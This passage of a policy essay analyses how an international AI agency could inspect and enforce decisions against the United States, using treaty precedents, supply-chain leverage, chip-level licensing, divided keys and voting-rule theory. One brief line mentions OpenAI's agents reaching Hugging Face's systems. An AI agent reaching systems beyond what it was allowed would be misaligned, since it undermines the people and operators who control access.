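| 34 | If the United States refused on day 4, it loses agreed benefits of membership | Benefits end unless 24 members vote to keep them | At most 20 would vote to keep them, so they end |

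If the American explanation is true, the United States can admit the inspectors and settle the case two months before the planned release. If the explanation is false, refusing access no longer gains the United States much time, because the refusal becomes an open breach on day 4 and the country loses its benefits thirty days later. The 13 uncommitted states never have to vote against the United States, because their abstentions help the inspectors at every stage except the finding.

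A finding that a member broke the rules should probably still require an ordinary majority of the board. If findings took effect unless most members rejected them, the inspectors' mistakes could become the agency's official view if half the board abstained. An order for access can be easier to obtain, because an unnecessary visit does less harm than a false finding.

### Where the procedure could fail

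The rule on access is open to abuse. Any eight of the 34 voting members could stop the others from blocking an inspection, so China and seven partners could repeatedly send inspectors into American data centres and delay a model's release each time. The United States and its allies could do the same to China. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its council consider charging the costs of an abusive inspection to the state that requested it. Under the test ban treaty, members can suspend such a state's right to request more inspections, and no state has to accept two at once. An AI agency could adopt all of these rules and also limit how long a single inspection may delay a model.

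Secrecy would be harder to manage than in chemical inspections. A chemical company can cover equipment that has nothing to do with weapons, and inspectors can still find the evidence they need. In the test case, the evidence of a violation is in the training logs, which are also among the company's most valuable secrets. Letting only a small team read them on site, as suggested earlier, would reduce the risk of a leak, but the United States would have to trust that team.

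The company would also have four days to alter its records before anybody arrived. To prevent this, every large data centre could send the agency a daily cryptographic fingerprint of its logs, a short code that reveals later changes without revealing the contents. The agency would also compare the logs with electricity use and chip records to check that they were accurate when the company made them.

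If the United States lost, it could dispute the procedure, as Russia and China did over Iran. It could argue that the inspectors' estimate was too weak to justify a request, so every later step was invalid. The charter should therefore start the time limit when a request is filed, regardless of the strength of the evidence. A standing court could hear objections afterwards while the measures stayed in force. Its judges would have to remain in office until the members replaced them by majority vote. Otherwise the United States could empty the court by blocking appointments, as it did with the WTO's Appellate Body.

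The company could move its next run to a country outside the agency, where the inspectors would have no right of entry. The founders could reduce this risk by making each member responsible for its companies' training runs at home and abroad. American officials would then have to obtain records from a foreign data centre, and the host government might refuse to release them.

These rules would make it harder to win support for the agency in Washington, where Congress has already given the president power to refuse chemical inspections on national security grounds. The best argument to make there is that the rules would apply to China too. The United States and eight allies on the board could get inspectors to a Chinese data centre in four days without China having a vote.

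## Could a decision against the strongest member be carried out?

Suppose the procedure works, and on day 34 the United States loses its membership benefits. A sceptic would say that nothing important has changed. The company still has its model, its chips and the protection of its government. Any state that wanted to boycott American AI, withhold chip parts or attack a data centre could have done so without an agency. States that feared Washington before the vote still fear it. On this view, a vote against a great power shows only how many governments already wanted to act, and there are rarely enough of them.

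Two small countries have put this argument to the test by winning cases against the United States.

### Nicaragua at the World Court

In the early 1980s the United States armed and paid the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the CIA organised the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. In April 1984 Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice, which settles legal disputes between states. When the Court decided that it could hear the case, the United States stopped taking part and later withdrew its general consent to such suits. On 27 June 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had broken international law, had to stop doing so and owed Nicaragua compensation.

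The Court cannot enforce its judgments. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, a state that has won a case can turn to the Security Council if the loser does not comply. Nicaragua first tried this in July 1986. According to the German journal *Vereinte Nationen*, 11 members voted for a resolution urging compliance, France, Britain and Thailand abstained, and the United States vetoed it. Congress then approved another $100 million for the Contras. Nicaragua's ambassador requested an emergency meeting (Astorga, 1986, *Letter dated 17 October 1986 from the Permanent Representative of Nicaragua*). The second draft resolution, as circulated by the United Nations, noted that American financing had continued and urged "full and immediate compliance". The vote on 28 October was the same as in July.

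Without the United States' veto, both drafts would have passed with two votes to spare. But neither contained a penalty, so the veto blocked only an appeal. Six days later the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, adopted the same appeal by 94 votes to 3 in *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 27 June 1986* (1986), but American money continued to reach the Contras.

Congress refused further military aid to the Contras in February 1988, but the judgment was probably a minor reason. By then a Central American peace plan was under way, and Congress had learned that officials had secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed the profits to the Contras. Nicaragua never received compensation, and a new Nicaraguan government on better terms with Washington dropped the claim in 1991.

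### Antigua at the WTO

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 100,000 people, had built an online betting industry that served mostly Americans. The United States prohibited these bets, and in 2003 Antigua complained to the World Trade Organization. It won in 2005, largely because American law appeared to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races while barring foreign companies from doing so.

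The United States kept the law and announced in 2007 that it would withdraw the trade commitment it had broken. WTO rules allow this if the country compensates other members. The United States offered the European Union, Japan and Canada better access to other service markets, but it never reached a settlement with Antigua.

Antigua asked for the right to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year. The United States thought $500,000 would be enough, and the arbitrators settled on $21 million. Countries usually retaliate with tariffs, but Antigua bought almost half its imports from the United States, so tariffs would mainly have raised prices for Antiguans. The arbitrators instead let Antigua suspend American intellectual property rights, for example by selling American films without paying their owners. WTO members gave final permission in January 2013, but more than ten years later Antigua had not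 used it. The United States had warned that doing so would hurt the chances of a settlement and discourage foreign investment.

Larger countries got more from their victories. In 2003 the WTO ruled against American tariffs on steel, and President Bush lifted them after the European Union prepared to tax about $2.2 billion of American exports. Brazil won a case against American cotton subsidies and in 2010 was ready to impose about $830 million in retaliation. The United States then agreed to pay Brazil's cotton industry $147 million a year and kept the subsidies until 2014.

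The sceptic is right that a ruling is worth little to a winner without a large market. But the rulings let the European Union and Brazil threaten a fixed and lawful amount of retaliation, which their markets alone did not, and the United States had no good legal ground for answering with tariffs of its own.

### What a vote can add

A vote can also help governments that would act together but not alone. Suppose four states supply essential parts for AI chips, and cutting off the United States works only if at least three of them take part. If it works, each of the four gains 5. The United States can retaliate with 12 in total damage, split evenly among the states that took part. A state that acts alone loses 12 and gains nothing, while three states acting together each lose 4 and gain 5, for a net gain of 1. All four might want to act and still do nothing, because none can be sure that the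 others will follow. A vote with a binding promise to act solves this problem.

The fourth state is also tempted to stay out. If the other three act, it gains 5 by staying out and only 2 by joining, because it would then bear 3 of the damage. The treaty would have to reduce its gain from staying out by more than 3.

These numbers are invented, and Washington might concentrate its retaliation on the weakest state. But they show the sceptic's mistake, which is to assume that each government decides without considering what it expects the others to do.

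An agreement can use this in several ways without the Security Council. Military force is the least promising, even though MIRI's draft treaty permits it as a "protective action", because an attack on American data centres could start a nuclear war.

### Refusing AI from uncertified countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose governments had adopted the common safety standards and could enforce them on their companies. Members would refuse imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, and they could stop exporting chips and other inputs to that country.

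Each country would write these restrictions into its own law, and the organisation could make this a condition of certification. A member that spared the United States would then lose its own certificate, which deals with the fourth state's temptation. Enforcement would be the default, as with the snapback of sanctions on Iran, and governments would have to act together to prevent it.

The scheme borrows from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization leaves enforcement to national regulators, but it audits them and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses other countries against the international standards and can keep their airlines out. In 2021 it downgraded Mexico, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until Mexico regained the higher rating more than two years later.

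In this example the strongest state enforces the decision. The closest case to the reverse, in which other states act against the strongest, came in March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months. China grounded the plane on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March, while the US regulator, the FAA, still considered it safe. The United States grounded it on 13 March. No international body had voted, but each regulator already had the legal power to close its airspace to the plane, and airlines had other planes to fly.

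A ban on one dangerous AI model could work in much the same way. A ban on all AI from the United States would be more like refusing every American aircraft. Importing countries would suffer much of the harm, because their companies and public services depend on American technology. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 per cent of the European cloud market in 2025. The US government could also retaliate by making American companies suspend foreign users, as it ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026.

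American companies could get around an import ban by running their models from subsidiaries in certified countries, or by selling software and designs without disclosing that AI had helped make them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. A narrower ban on buying access to listed models would be easier to enforce against banks, hospitals and government offices, though private users could still evade it.

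The United States could also challenge the ban at the WTO, but if it won, the other side could appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

Some evidence suggests that trade penalties help. Trager and colleagues cite a study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. But governments may add trade rules mainly to treaties they already mean to keep, so the penalties might explain only part of the difference. Few of those treaties had to work against the largest economy in the world. Trager and colleagues also warn that if a few key markets left, the others might stop enforcing the rules, and the United States is one of those key markets.

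Members would have to pass the necessary laws before any dispute arose. Once an American company stood accused, every parliament would be voting on whether to punish the United States, and American diplomats could pressure them one at a time.

### Withholding machines, chips and memory

A handful of companies outside the United States make things that American AI developers cannot easily replace:

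- ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it gets their mirrors from the German company Zeiss.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, had about 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2025 and a still larger share for the most advanced chips.
- SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, shipped nearly 80 per cent of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need in the same quarter. The American company Micron shipped the rest.
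- Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals for advanced chips.

This concentration is unusual even for dangerous technology. Belfield notes that each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But he designed his chip agreement to work with the United States as one of the suppliers. He suggests a register of advanced chips could start with reports from only six companies, five of them American: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

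The United States could also retaliate against the suppliers through the same supply chain. ASML's machines use a light source made in San Diego. American companies lead in chip-design software and make many of the other tools in TSMC's factories. The US government already claims the right to restrict foreign products made with American technology, so it could try to stop TSMC from supplying anyone else.

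Taiwan would lose the most from a boycott. North American customers provided about three quarters of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and Taiwan relies on American support against China. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands also depend on the United States for their defence. According to Belfield, they joined the controls on China partly because of their alliances with Washington. Those same alliances make them very unlikely to cut off American companies.

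A cut-off would also work slowly. If American computing capacity would otherwise double in a year, a complete boycott for that year would leave the country with half of what it had planned, but no less than it had at the start. The company in the test case already has enough chips for its next run. TSMC has also begun making advanced chips in Arizona, and an American government could order that plant to serve domestic customers first. The plant would still need foreign materials and spare parts, and in 2025 its AI chips went to Taiwan for final assembly.

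Supply pressure has nevertheless worked against the United States. In October 2025 China announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, but the two governments agreed a truce within three weeks. China suspended the new controls for a year, while the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to many more Chinese companies. China acted without a vote, which supports the sceptic. Unlike the countries that make AI chips, it also did not need American protection.

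In his paper for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that supplier countries could threaten to withhold chips or machines, or to sell them to China, unless the United States accepted an international project. He grants that this is far from how they behave now, but thinks they might take the risk if they expected an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave them powerless. The argument is reasonable, but the same fear might equally push them to seek a private deal with Washington. The threat would be more credible if the suppliers agreed in advance when to use it and how to compensate Taiwan.

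### Kill switches and divided keys

Members would not need to rely on threats if controls were built into the machines. Under MacAskill's plan, half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. The switches are meant to stop an American government from seizing the data centres after the project produces AGI.

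If each of the nine founders could shut down a data centre alone, each would have a veto over running it. Mistakes would also become more likely. If every founder had an independent 1 per cent chance each year of triggering a shutdown by accident or in a political quarrel, the chance of at least one shutdown that year would be 8.6 per cent. A shutdown would harm the data centre's customers, which might include hospitals, as well as its owners.

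An American government that controlled the site could also send engineers to disconnect the switch. It would be safer to design the chips to stop unless they regularly received a signed licence. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie 2025), the last report in a series on security devices for AI chips, discusses licences that any one of several major states could sign. This would protect each state from malicious shutdowns, but the United States could license its own chips forever. If all nine founders had to sign, each would have a kill switch again. Requiring six of the nine signatures would let any four founders stop the chips by refusing to sign.

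MacAskill would also divide control of the finished model. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

Mathematicians have known how to do this since 1979. The project encrypts the weights with a secret numerical key. It then picks a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, and gives each founder a different point elsewhere on its curve. Six points determine the polynomial, so any six founders can calculate the key. Five founders learn nothing about the key from their points, because every possible key remains equally likely.

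The method protects a model in storage much better than a model in use. The chips need the decrypted weights to answer a question, so whoever controls the building may be able to copy them. The United States would host half the data centres, and it could also copy an unfinished version during training or train a new model elsewhere. Dividing the key is useless once a complete copy exists, so the founders would have to do it before training began, but in the test case the American company already has a complete copy.

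### Chips that need six signatures

Aarne and Petrie describe a more ambitious system, in which each AI chip has a small "guarantee processor" that checks what the chip may do. It could, for example, block any training run above a limit. The chip accepts new rules only if enough states have signed them cryptographically. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, so an owner cannot keep the old rules by refusing to install the new ones.

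Suppose that nine states hold signing keys, including the United States and China. New rules need six signatures and last 90 days, and any five states can extend the old rules. After the inspectors' report, some members want to block every run above a tenth of L unless inspectors have approved it. The result depends on how many states refuse to sign:

| States that refuse | The new rules | The old rules |
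|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | Take effect | Expire on schedule |
| 4 | Fail | Expire, unless one of the other five helps to extend them |
| 5 or more | Fail | Continue, because those who refuse can extend them |

If *k* of *n* states must sign, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 of them to block a change, which is four here. (Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, but three refusals would still leave six signatures.) The United States would need three partners. If it found only two, its companies would have to install the new rules or lose the full use of their chips when the old rules expired. If it found exactly three, the other five states could still let the old rules lapse, but this would stop their own chips too.

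A chip whose rules have expired could lock completely, or it could fall back on a permanent "baseline" that allows small computations and perhaps models the signatories have already approved. With a baseline, the United States could reject a new rule without shutting down its hospitals' AI systems, but its companies could no longer train frontier models. Aarne and Petrie think major states would not accept even this indefinitely and would probably demand a veto over new rules. They also expect a baseline to be very hard to build into the first versions.

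Buyers would pay for the extra hardware. If the two sides did not trust each other's designs, a chip could carry two guarantee processors, one from each side, and lock if their results differed. In the report's rough example, using two processors might raise the added cost from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent.

The United States could try to tamper with the chips, so inspectors would test a random sample. If a state had altered 1,000 chips and inspectors tested one chip in every 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. With 5,000 altered chips, the chance would be above 99 per cent. A large illegal run would therefore be hard to hide among new chips, but stealing a model might take only one altered chip, which inspectors would probably miss.

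The United States could also start making chips without the processor. No country has a complete supply chain of its own, so this would take time, and the others could respond. The chips that companies already own are a more immediate problem because they have no such processor. The system would work only after new chips had replaced most of the old ones or inspectors had accounted for them. Washington would have to agree to the system years before knowing which decisions its rivals would make.

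Some of the components exist, but nobody has combined them into a system that could restrain a great power:

| Technique | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Keys divided among several holders | Seven people from different countries hold parts of the backup for the internet's main naming key, and any five can help recover it | Governments that share the key to a frontier model |
| Chips that prove which firmware they run | Nvidia has sold AI chips with this feature since 2023 | A design that rival governments trust and the owner cannot tamper with |
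| Kill switches | Owners can shut down their own data centres remotely | A switch that foreign governments control and the host cannot bypass |
| Chip rules that need *k* of *n* signatures | Signed updates and open-source security chips | The guarantee processor, the baseline and the agreement between states |

Chip companies have a commercial reason to resist kill switches. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its chips. Nvidia replied in August that its chips had no kill switches and should never have any. American customers would worry just as much about foreign control of their chips.

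### Findings without force

Supporters of publishing findings argue that they matter even when nobody can punish the violator, because people inside the accused country can use them. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and is one of Trager's models, faulted the United States in its 2006 and 2016 reviews for letting people own companies anonymously. No other country imposed sanctions, but the criticism helped American campaigners, and at the start of 2021 Congress required most small companies to tell the government who owned them. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted all domestic companies from the requirement.

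A finding can evidently help to change American law, but here it took about fifteen years, and an AI model can become obsolete in one. The administration after next then largely undid the change.

Employees might respond faster than legislators. Nearly 1,400 people at leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow frontier development. Some of them might refuse to work on a model that an agency had found illegal. They would be more likely to believe inspectors who had examined the evidence than an accusation from Beijing.

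A finding can also deter a violation if it comes early enough. In a simple model by Aarne and Petrie, two powers each value keeping an agreement at 1. Winning an AI race is worth *W*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If *d* is the risk that a race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the chance that the first state to cheat wins when no catastrophe occurs, cheating pays only if

*W*(1 − *d*)*p* > 1.

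Suppose that *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 20 per cent. If the cheater has a 90 per cent chance of winning, cheating has a value of 1.08 and is worthwhile. If early detection lets the other side catch up and cuts that chance to 75 per cent, the value falls to 0.90, and cheating is no longer worthwhile even if nobody punishes the cheater.

China might learn of an American violation from its own satellites and spies, so it would need the agency less than most members would. The United States would also have to believe that a race could end in catastrophe. If it thought the risk was close to zero, it would gain from cheating even at 75 per cent, and the others would learn from the finding only that they were behind.

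## What wider inclusion costs in speed and what it buys

Every way of enforcing a decision against the United States depends on other governments, and those that risk American retaliation will want a say in the decision first. The usual worry is that including so many governments would make the agency too slow to keep up with AI.

### Delay against the risk of being outvoted

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out the standard theory of this trade-off in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They explain that a voting rule places two burdens on each member. The time and effort of reaching agreement rise with the number of members who must agree. The harm from decisions that the other members impose falls with that number and disappears under unanimity. The best rule minimizes the sum of these burdens. A single ruler would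 decide fastest, but members that expected to disagree with the ruler would not accept one.

Much of the delay comes from bargaining. Under unanimity, every member must agree, so each can hide how much it wants a deal and hold out for a better one. Under majority rule, the others can seek another state's vote if one member is stubborn. Suppose two agencies each need 18 votes to act, but one has 18 members and the other has 35. Any member of the smaller agency can block a decision by holding out, while a state in the larger one that asks too much can lose its place in the majority to one of the 17 others. The larger agency will probably decide faster, even though it includes almost twice as many states.

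NATO decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In March 2011 a coalition led by France, Britain and the United States began bombing Libyan government forces. Turkey, a NATO member outside the coalition, wanted the alliance to take control so that Turkey could restrain France. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) reports that France resisted and Turkey blocked NATO's planning. NATO took over the whole operation at the end of the month, after the coalition had been bombing for almost two weeks.

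The American law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes apply the same theory to states and call the second cost "exploitation". According to Forethought, they expect groups of similar states to accept smaller majorities, because a state loses less when states like itself outvote it. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014), they find every system now in use unsatisfactory, and blame this less on the great powers than on the difficulty of finding a rule both efficient and fair to the minority.

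Posner and Sykes suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a price that rises with the square of the number bought. Twenty states that bought one vote each would pay 20 in total, while the United States would have to pay 441 for the 21 votes needed to outvote them. They concede that this may be too unusual to adopt soon. The United States might also be willing to pay 441 to win a case about its most valuable company.

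The theory also supports different voting thresholds for different decisions. A state can reasonably accept a low threshold for inspections but insist on a high one for banning a model, since a mistaken ban could cost its companies billions.

### Coleman's power to act

The sociologist James Coleman found a way to measure how hard a voting rule makes it to pass anything. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), he counted all the ways in which members could vote and asked how many of them would pass a motion. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting Rule*, gives the formula. With *n* members who each vote yes or no there are 2ⁿ possible line-ups. If *W* of them pass the motion, the body's power to act is

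*A* = *W* / 2ⁿ.

Nine members voting yes or no can produce 512 combinations of votes. If the United States has a veto and motions otherwise need a simple majority, a motion passes only when the United States and at least four of the other eight members vote yes, which happens in 163 combinations. If China also has a veto, both countries and at least three of the other seven members must vote yes, which happens in 99.

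Coleman also measured the power of a single member. The last two columns below show how often the United States could defeat a passing motion by switching its vote to no, and how often it could make a failing one pass by switching to yes.

| Rule for nine members | Line-ups that pass | Power to act (%) | Passing motions the US could defeat (%) | Failing motions the US could rescue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
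| Simple majority | 256 | 50.0 | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| Six of nine | 130 | 25.4 | 43.1 | 14.7 |
| Simple majority, US veto | 163 | 31.8 | 100 | 46.7 |
| Simple majority, US and Chinese vetoes | 99 | 19.3 | 100 | 24.0 |
| Unanimity | 1 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.2 |

By this measure, one veto does less damage than a two-thirds rule. The table also shows that a veto for the United States alone would greatly increase its power to get things done. China would hardly agree to that. If both countries had vetoes, the United States could turn slightly fewer failing motions into passing ones than it could with no vetoes. It could block agency action against itself but would find it harder to use the agency against others.

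In the UN Security Council, 848 of the 32,768 possible combinations of yes and no votes pass a resolution, or 2.6 per cent. Before the Council grew from 11 members to 15 in 1965, the share was 2.8 per cent. Coleman concluded that the Council's rules had nearly immobilised it from the start.

*Squaring the circle?* (Hosli, Moody and colleagues, 2011) uses the same index to compare proposals for reforming the Council. Adding nine seats, for a total of 24, while keeping the five vetoes would lower the Council's power to act by half a percentage point, to 2.1 per cent. With 24 members and no vetoes, it would rise to 27.1 per cent. An African Union proposal to add six permanent members with vetoes and some members without would lower it to 0.05 per cent. Adding vetoes would therefore reduce the Council's power to act much more than adding seats.

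Under a simple majority, the index stays at 50 per cent for any odd number of members, whether 9 or 99. Under a two-thirds rule, it falls from 25.4 per cent with 9 members to less than 0.1 per cent with 99. Yet the UN General Assembly, which is almost twice that size, often reaches two-thirds majorities. The index doesn't reflect this because it gives every combination of votes the same weight, as if each state tossed a coin.

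Leech defends the coin tosses as a way to study the voting rule apart from the politics, and Coleman warned that his index was no basis for predicting behaviour. Hosli and colleagues note that "no" votes are rare in the Security Council, because members trade favours and seldom call a vote they expect to lose. They also tested what happens if the permanent members' votes are related, using the General Assembly's records from 1946 to 2002. Britain and France often voted with the United States, while the Soviet Union and later Russia tended to vote against it. The results hardly changed, because the two effects roughly cancelled out. But they still assumed that each state was as likely to vote yes as no.

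In the test case the United States would certainly vote no. If the other eight members still voted by coin toss, the finding would pass 36 per cent of the time under a simple majority, 14 per cent of the time under a six-of-nine rule, and never if the United States had a veto.

A weak resolution also counts as a success in the index. In 2004 France proposed a Security Council resolution on children in armed conflict, based on a report that listed Chechnya and Northern Ireland. Russia and Britain objected in private. According to Hosli and colleagues, the Council changed "armed conflicts" to "situations of concern" and adopted the text unanimously. An AI agency could likewise get its resolutions adopted by weakening their wording, for example by citing "irregularities" in a data centre instead of a violation.

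Under reverse voting, a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless 31 of 39 members vote to stop it, so the council's power to act on the index is more than 99.9 per cent. The test ban council has 51 members and needs at least 30 votes in favour of an inspection, so its power to act is only about 13 per cent even if every member votes. The two councils differ little in size, so nearly all of the gap comes from whether an inspection goes ahead by default.

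### What the data show

Blake and Payton collected the founding rules of 266 organisations created between 1944 and 2005. They recorded how each organisation's highest body decided ordinary substantive matters, then estimated how that rule varied with the organisation's subject, size and founders. A focus on security raised the predicted chance of a unanimity rule by 48 percentage points, while having more founders lowered it. For an organisation outside security and economics, with no major power among its founders, the predicted chance was about 50 per cent with 5 founders, 25 per cent with 15 and close to zero with more than 40.

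An AI agency would be a security body with many members, so these two patterns suggest opposite conclusions about it. Major powers also tend to get weighted votes, although the effect was only 8 points.

The data show which voting rules governments chose, which is useful evidence of what they will accept. Blake and Payton did not measure speed, so the data cannot show whether organisations with unanimity rules were slower. They also had to reduce each organisation to one rule, and they found no voting rule for about a fifth of the organisations they looked into.

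*What Consensus?* (Gould 2016) found a widespread and abrupt rise in decisions by consensus in a separate set of 219 organisations. The formal voting rule can still matter in such bodies. Blake and Payton point out that states often let a measure pass because they know they would lose a vote. Consensus is therefore much quicker when the measure could otherwise go to a majority vote than when a state could veto it, even if the minutes look the same.

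*Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, by the economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli, explains why states so often choose unanimity despite the delays. In the paper's model, nobody can force a country to obey, so a country that loses a vote will comply only if it values future cooperation enough. Unanimity avoids this problem because no country can be outvoted, and it is the best rule in the model under a wide range of conditions. Majority rule works better among countries that usually agree.

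This is a problem for an agency that decides by majority and includes the United States and China. But members comply with unanimous decisions partly because any decision a member would disobey is never adopted. That is tolerable when members are choosing joint projects, but when the agency has to judge a violation, the violator can veto any ruling against it.

Forethought also summarises a survey of people who work for international organisations. The staff thought that consensus rules made their organisations worse at solving problems. They rated regional organisations above global ones for both problem-solving and legitimacy, which suggests that more members don't automatically bring more legitimacy. The survey is at best suggestive, because staff may blame governments for delays that have other causes, and regional bodies differ from global ones in much more than size.

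### Twelve hours or five years

International bodies take, or allow themselves, anywhere from hours to years to decide. To compare these times with the pace of AI, the table uses an estimate, cited by Scher and colleagues, that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given model by two-thirds a year. The last column shows how far the computing needed would fall while each body was deciding.

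| Procedure | Time | Fall in computing needed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons council: stopping a challenge inspection | 12 hours | Under 1 |
| Test ban council: deciding on an inspection | 96 hours | 1 |
| Iran nuclear deal: access to a suspicious site | Up to 24 days | 7 |
| UN snapback: return of sanctions | 30 days | 9 |
| IAEA on North Korea in 1993: request for access to referral | 35 days | 10 |
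| IAEA on Iran: second finding to referral | Almost 15 months | 75 |
| IAEA on Syria: first visit to finding | 3 years | 96 |
| IMF: agreement on new quotas to their taking effect | 5 years | Over 99 |

The first two procedures are untested, so their times are only the limits set by treaty. The snapback did meet its 30-day limit in 2025. Subject to that caveat, the number of members explains little of the difference in speed. The chemical weapons treaty has 193 members and the shortest deadline on the list. In the North Korean and Syrian cases, the IAEA's board had about the same number of members and the same voting rule, yet one case took about thirty times as long as the other. The slow cases either had no deadline or allowed one state to hold them up.

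Panke, Hohlstein and Polat, in *Constitutions of International Organisations*, observe that founding treaties often provide for discussion but limit the time for it. These limits speed up decisions but can make them worse and less legitimate. An AI board with 12 hours to decide on an inspection would barely have time to translate the evidence. A deadline that short is acceptable for an inspection but not for a ban.

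Governments have had trouble meeting even the slower standard in 2026. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems in July, and the General Assembly scheduled its informal plenary on frontier AI for 15 December. In those five months, the company in the test case could have finished a run of 3L with several weeks left. The quickest intervention of the year was by a single government, the United States, which ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models.

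### What the extra members bring

The clearest benefit of admitting more members is that it leaves fewer countries where a banned training run could take place. Suppose that ten countries outside the agency have enough chips for such a run, and that each has a 5 per cent chance per year of allowing one. The chance that at least one does so is 40 per cent a year. If seven of them join and keep to the limit, it falls to 14 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why the agency should care most about countries that have large data centres or could soon build them. Admitting Barbados would do little to reduce this risk, and the reasons to include it are mostly about fairness.

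Members with a real vote may also comply more readily. Blake and Payton argue that under equal votes most states can expect to win some of the time, so they have a reason to respect the decisions they lose. Under weighted votes a small state may never win, so it has less reason to comply. The argument is plausible, but nobody has shown how large the effect is, and it is weaker for a state that expects to be in the minority every time, as the United States might.

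Votes also affect who gets the agency's help. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026), an economics paper on how international organisations spend their money, reports that where voting power depends on financial contributions, large economies can steer resources towards the partners they prefer. It finds no sign of this in more democratic bodies such as the UN. An AI agency might distribute computing power, safety tools or access to models, and a country that expected these to go to countries America favours would have little reason to accept inspectors.

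Weak states can ask for a right to leave instead of a vote. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that this right is more common where members can lose a vote. They interpret it as insurance for weak states against later changes in policy. For an AI agency, it has a serious drawback, because a country that leaves takes its data centres with it. Giving small states more influence over the rules may be a less damaging way to keep them.

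### A small council under a wide assembly

An agency does not have to give every state a say in every decision. All members can meet in an assembly that elects a council, approves the budget and sets general policy, while the council handles individual cases. The IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation both work roughly like this.

The elected members of a small council can have real influence even alongside permanent members with vetoes. Helou and Hosli (2026) find that elected members of the Security Council gain it by co-sponsoring resolutions and forming coalitions. But powerful states also have reason to buy their votes. Hosli and colleagues cite a study that found American aid to a country rises by 59 per cent on average when it joins the Security Council. In the test case, the uncommitted members of an AI council could expect similar increases in aid. A larger council would make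 this more expensive, since the United States would have more votes to buy.

The assembly could also review a decision after it takes effect. The council might order immediate access to the training logs, and the assembly could then cancel the order by majority vote within 60 days. Every member would have a say, but none could delay the inspectors by asking for more discussion. This only suits measures that the agency can undo, and cancelling an order would not take back what China had already learned from an American company's files.

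### Double majorities

A double majority requires separate majorities in two groups or by two measures. The most useful example for AI is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states have phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

The parties to the Protocol first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. At first, this majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of those chemicals, which favoured rich countries. A 1990 amendment instead required a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. A tighter limit normally binds every party six months after the formal notice, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Controls on new chemicals need a full amendment, which binds only the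 states that accept it.

The parties have always reached consensus on these adjustments, so the voting rule has served only as a fallback. They have still moved quickly. In 1987 they agreed that industrial countries would halve their use of the main ozone-damaging gases. In 1990 they changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996. An AI agency will need a similar way to tighten its limits quickly, because a fixed limit on training gets weaker every year.

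A double majority is less of a burden than it sounds by Coleman's measure, which is the share of possible voting line-ups that pass a motion. If two groups with an odd number of members each vote by simple majority, both approve a motion in a quarter of line-ups, whatever their size. The Protocol's additional two-thirds rule would lower this share. MIRI's two-member council also scores a quarter, because a motion passes only if both members vote yes. An agency of a hundred states, divided into two such groups, could therefore match the council's score without giving any state a veto.

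The result depends on how the founders draw the groups. If the group of leading AI powers includes only the United States and China, a majority requires both, so each has a veto again. With seven states in the group, four would be enough.

Counting AI capacity instead of states could let one country block every decision. The Council of the European Union normally needs the support of 55 per cent of its members, representing 65 per cent of the population, to pass a decision. If an AI agency adopted this rule but replaced population with computing power, the United States could block anything alone once it held more than 35 per cent of the total. The EU prevents this by requiring a minority that blocks on population to include at least four states.

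An older proposal by Richard Hudson, an American campaigner, went further. It would have made UN General Assembly decisions binding if the countries supporting them made up a majority of states, held most of the world's population and paid most of the UN's budget (Foreign Service Journal, 2006). The United States pays 22 per cent of the regular budget, so it could not have blocked the budget majority alone.

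Double majorities work better for changing the rules than for deciding cases against a member. If a finding in the test case needed the votes of four of the seven leading AI states, China would have to win over three others from countries such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea. The outcome would then depend on America's closest allies, no matter how many other members believed the inspectors.

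### Starting with a few

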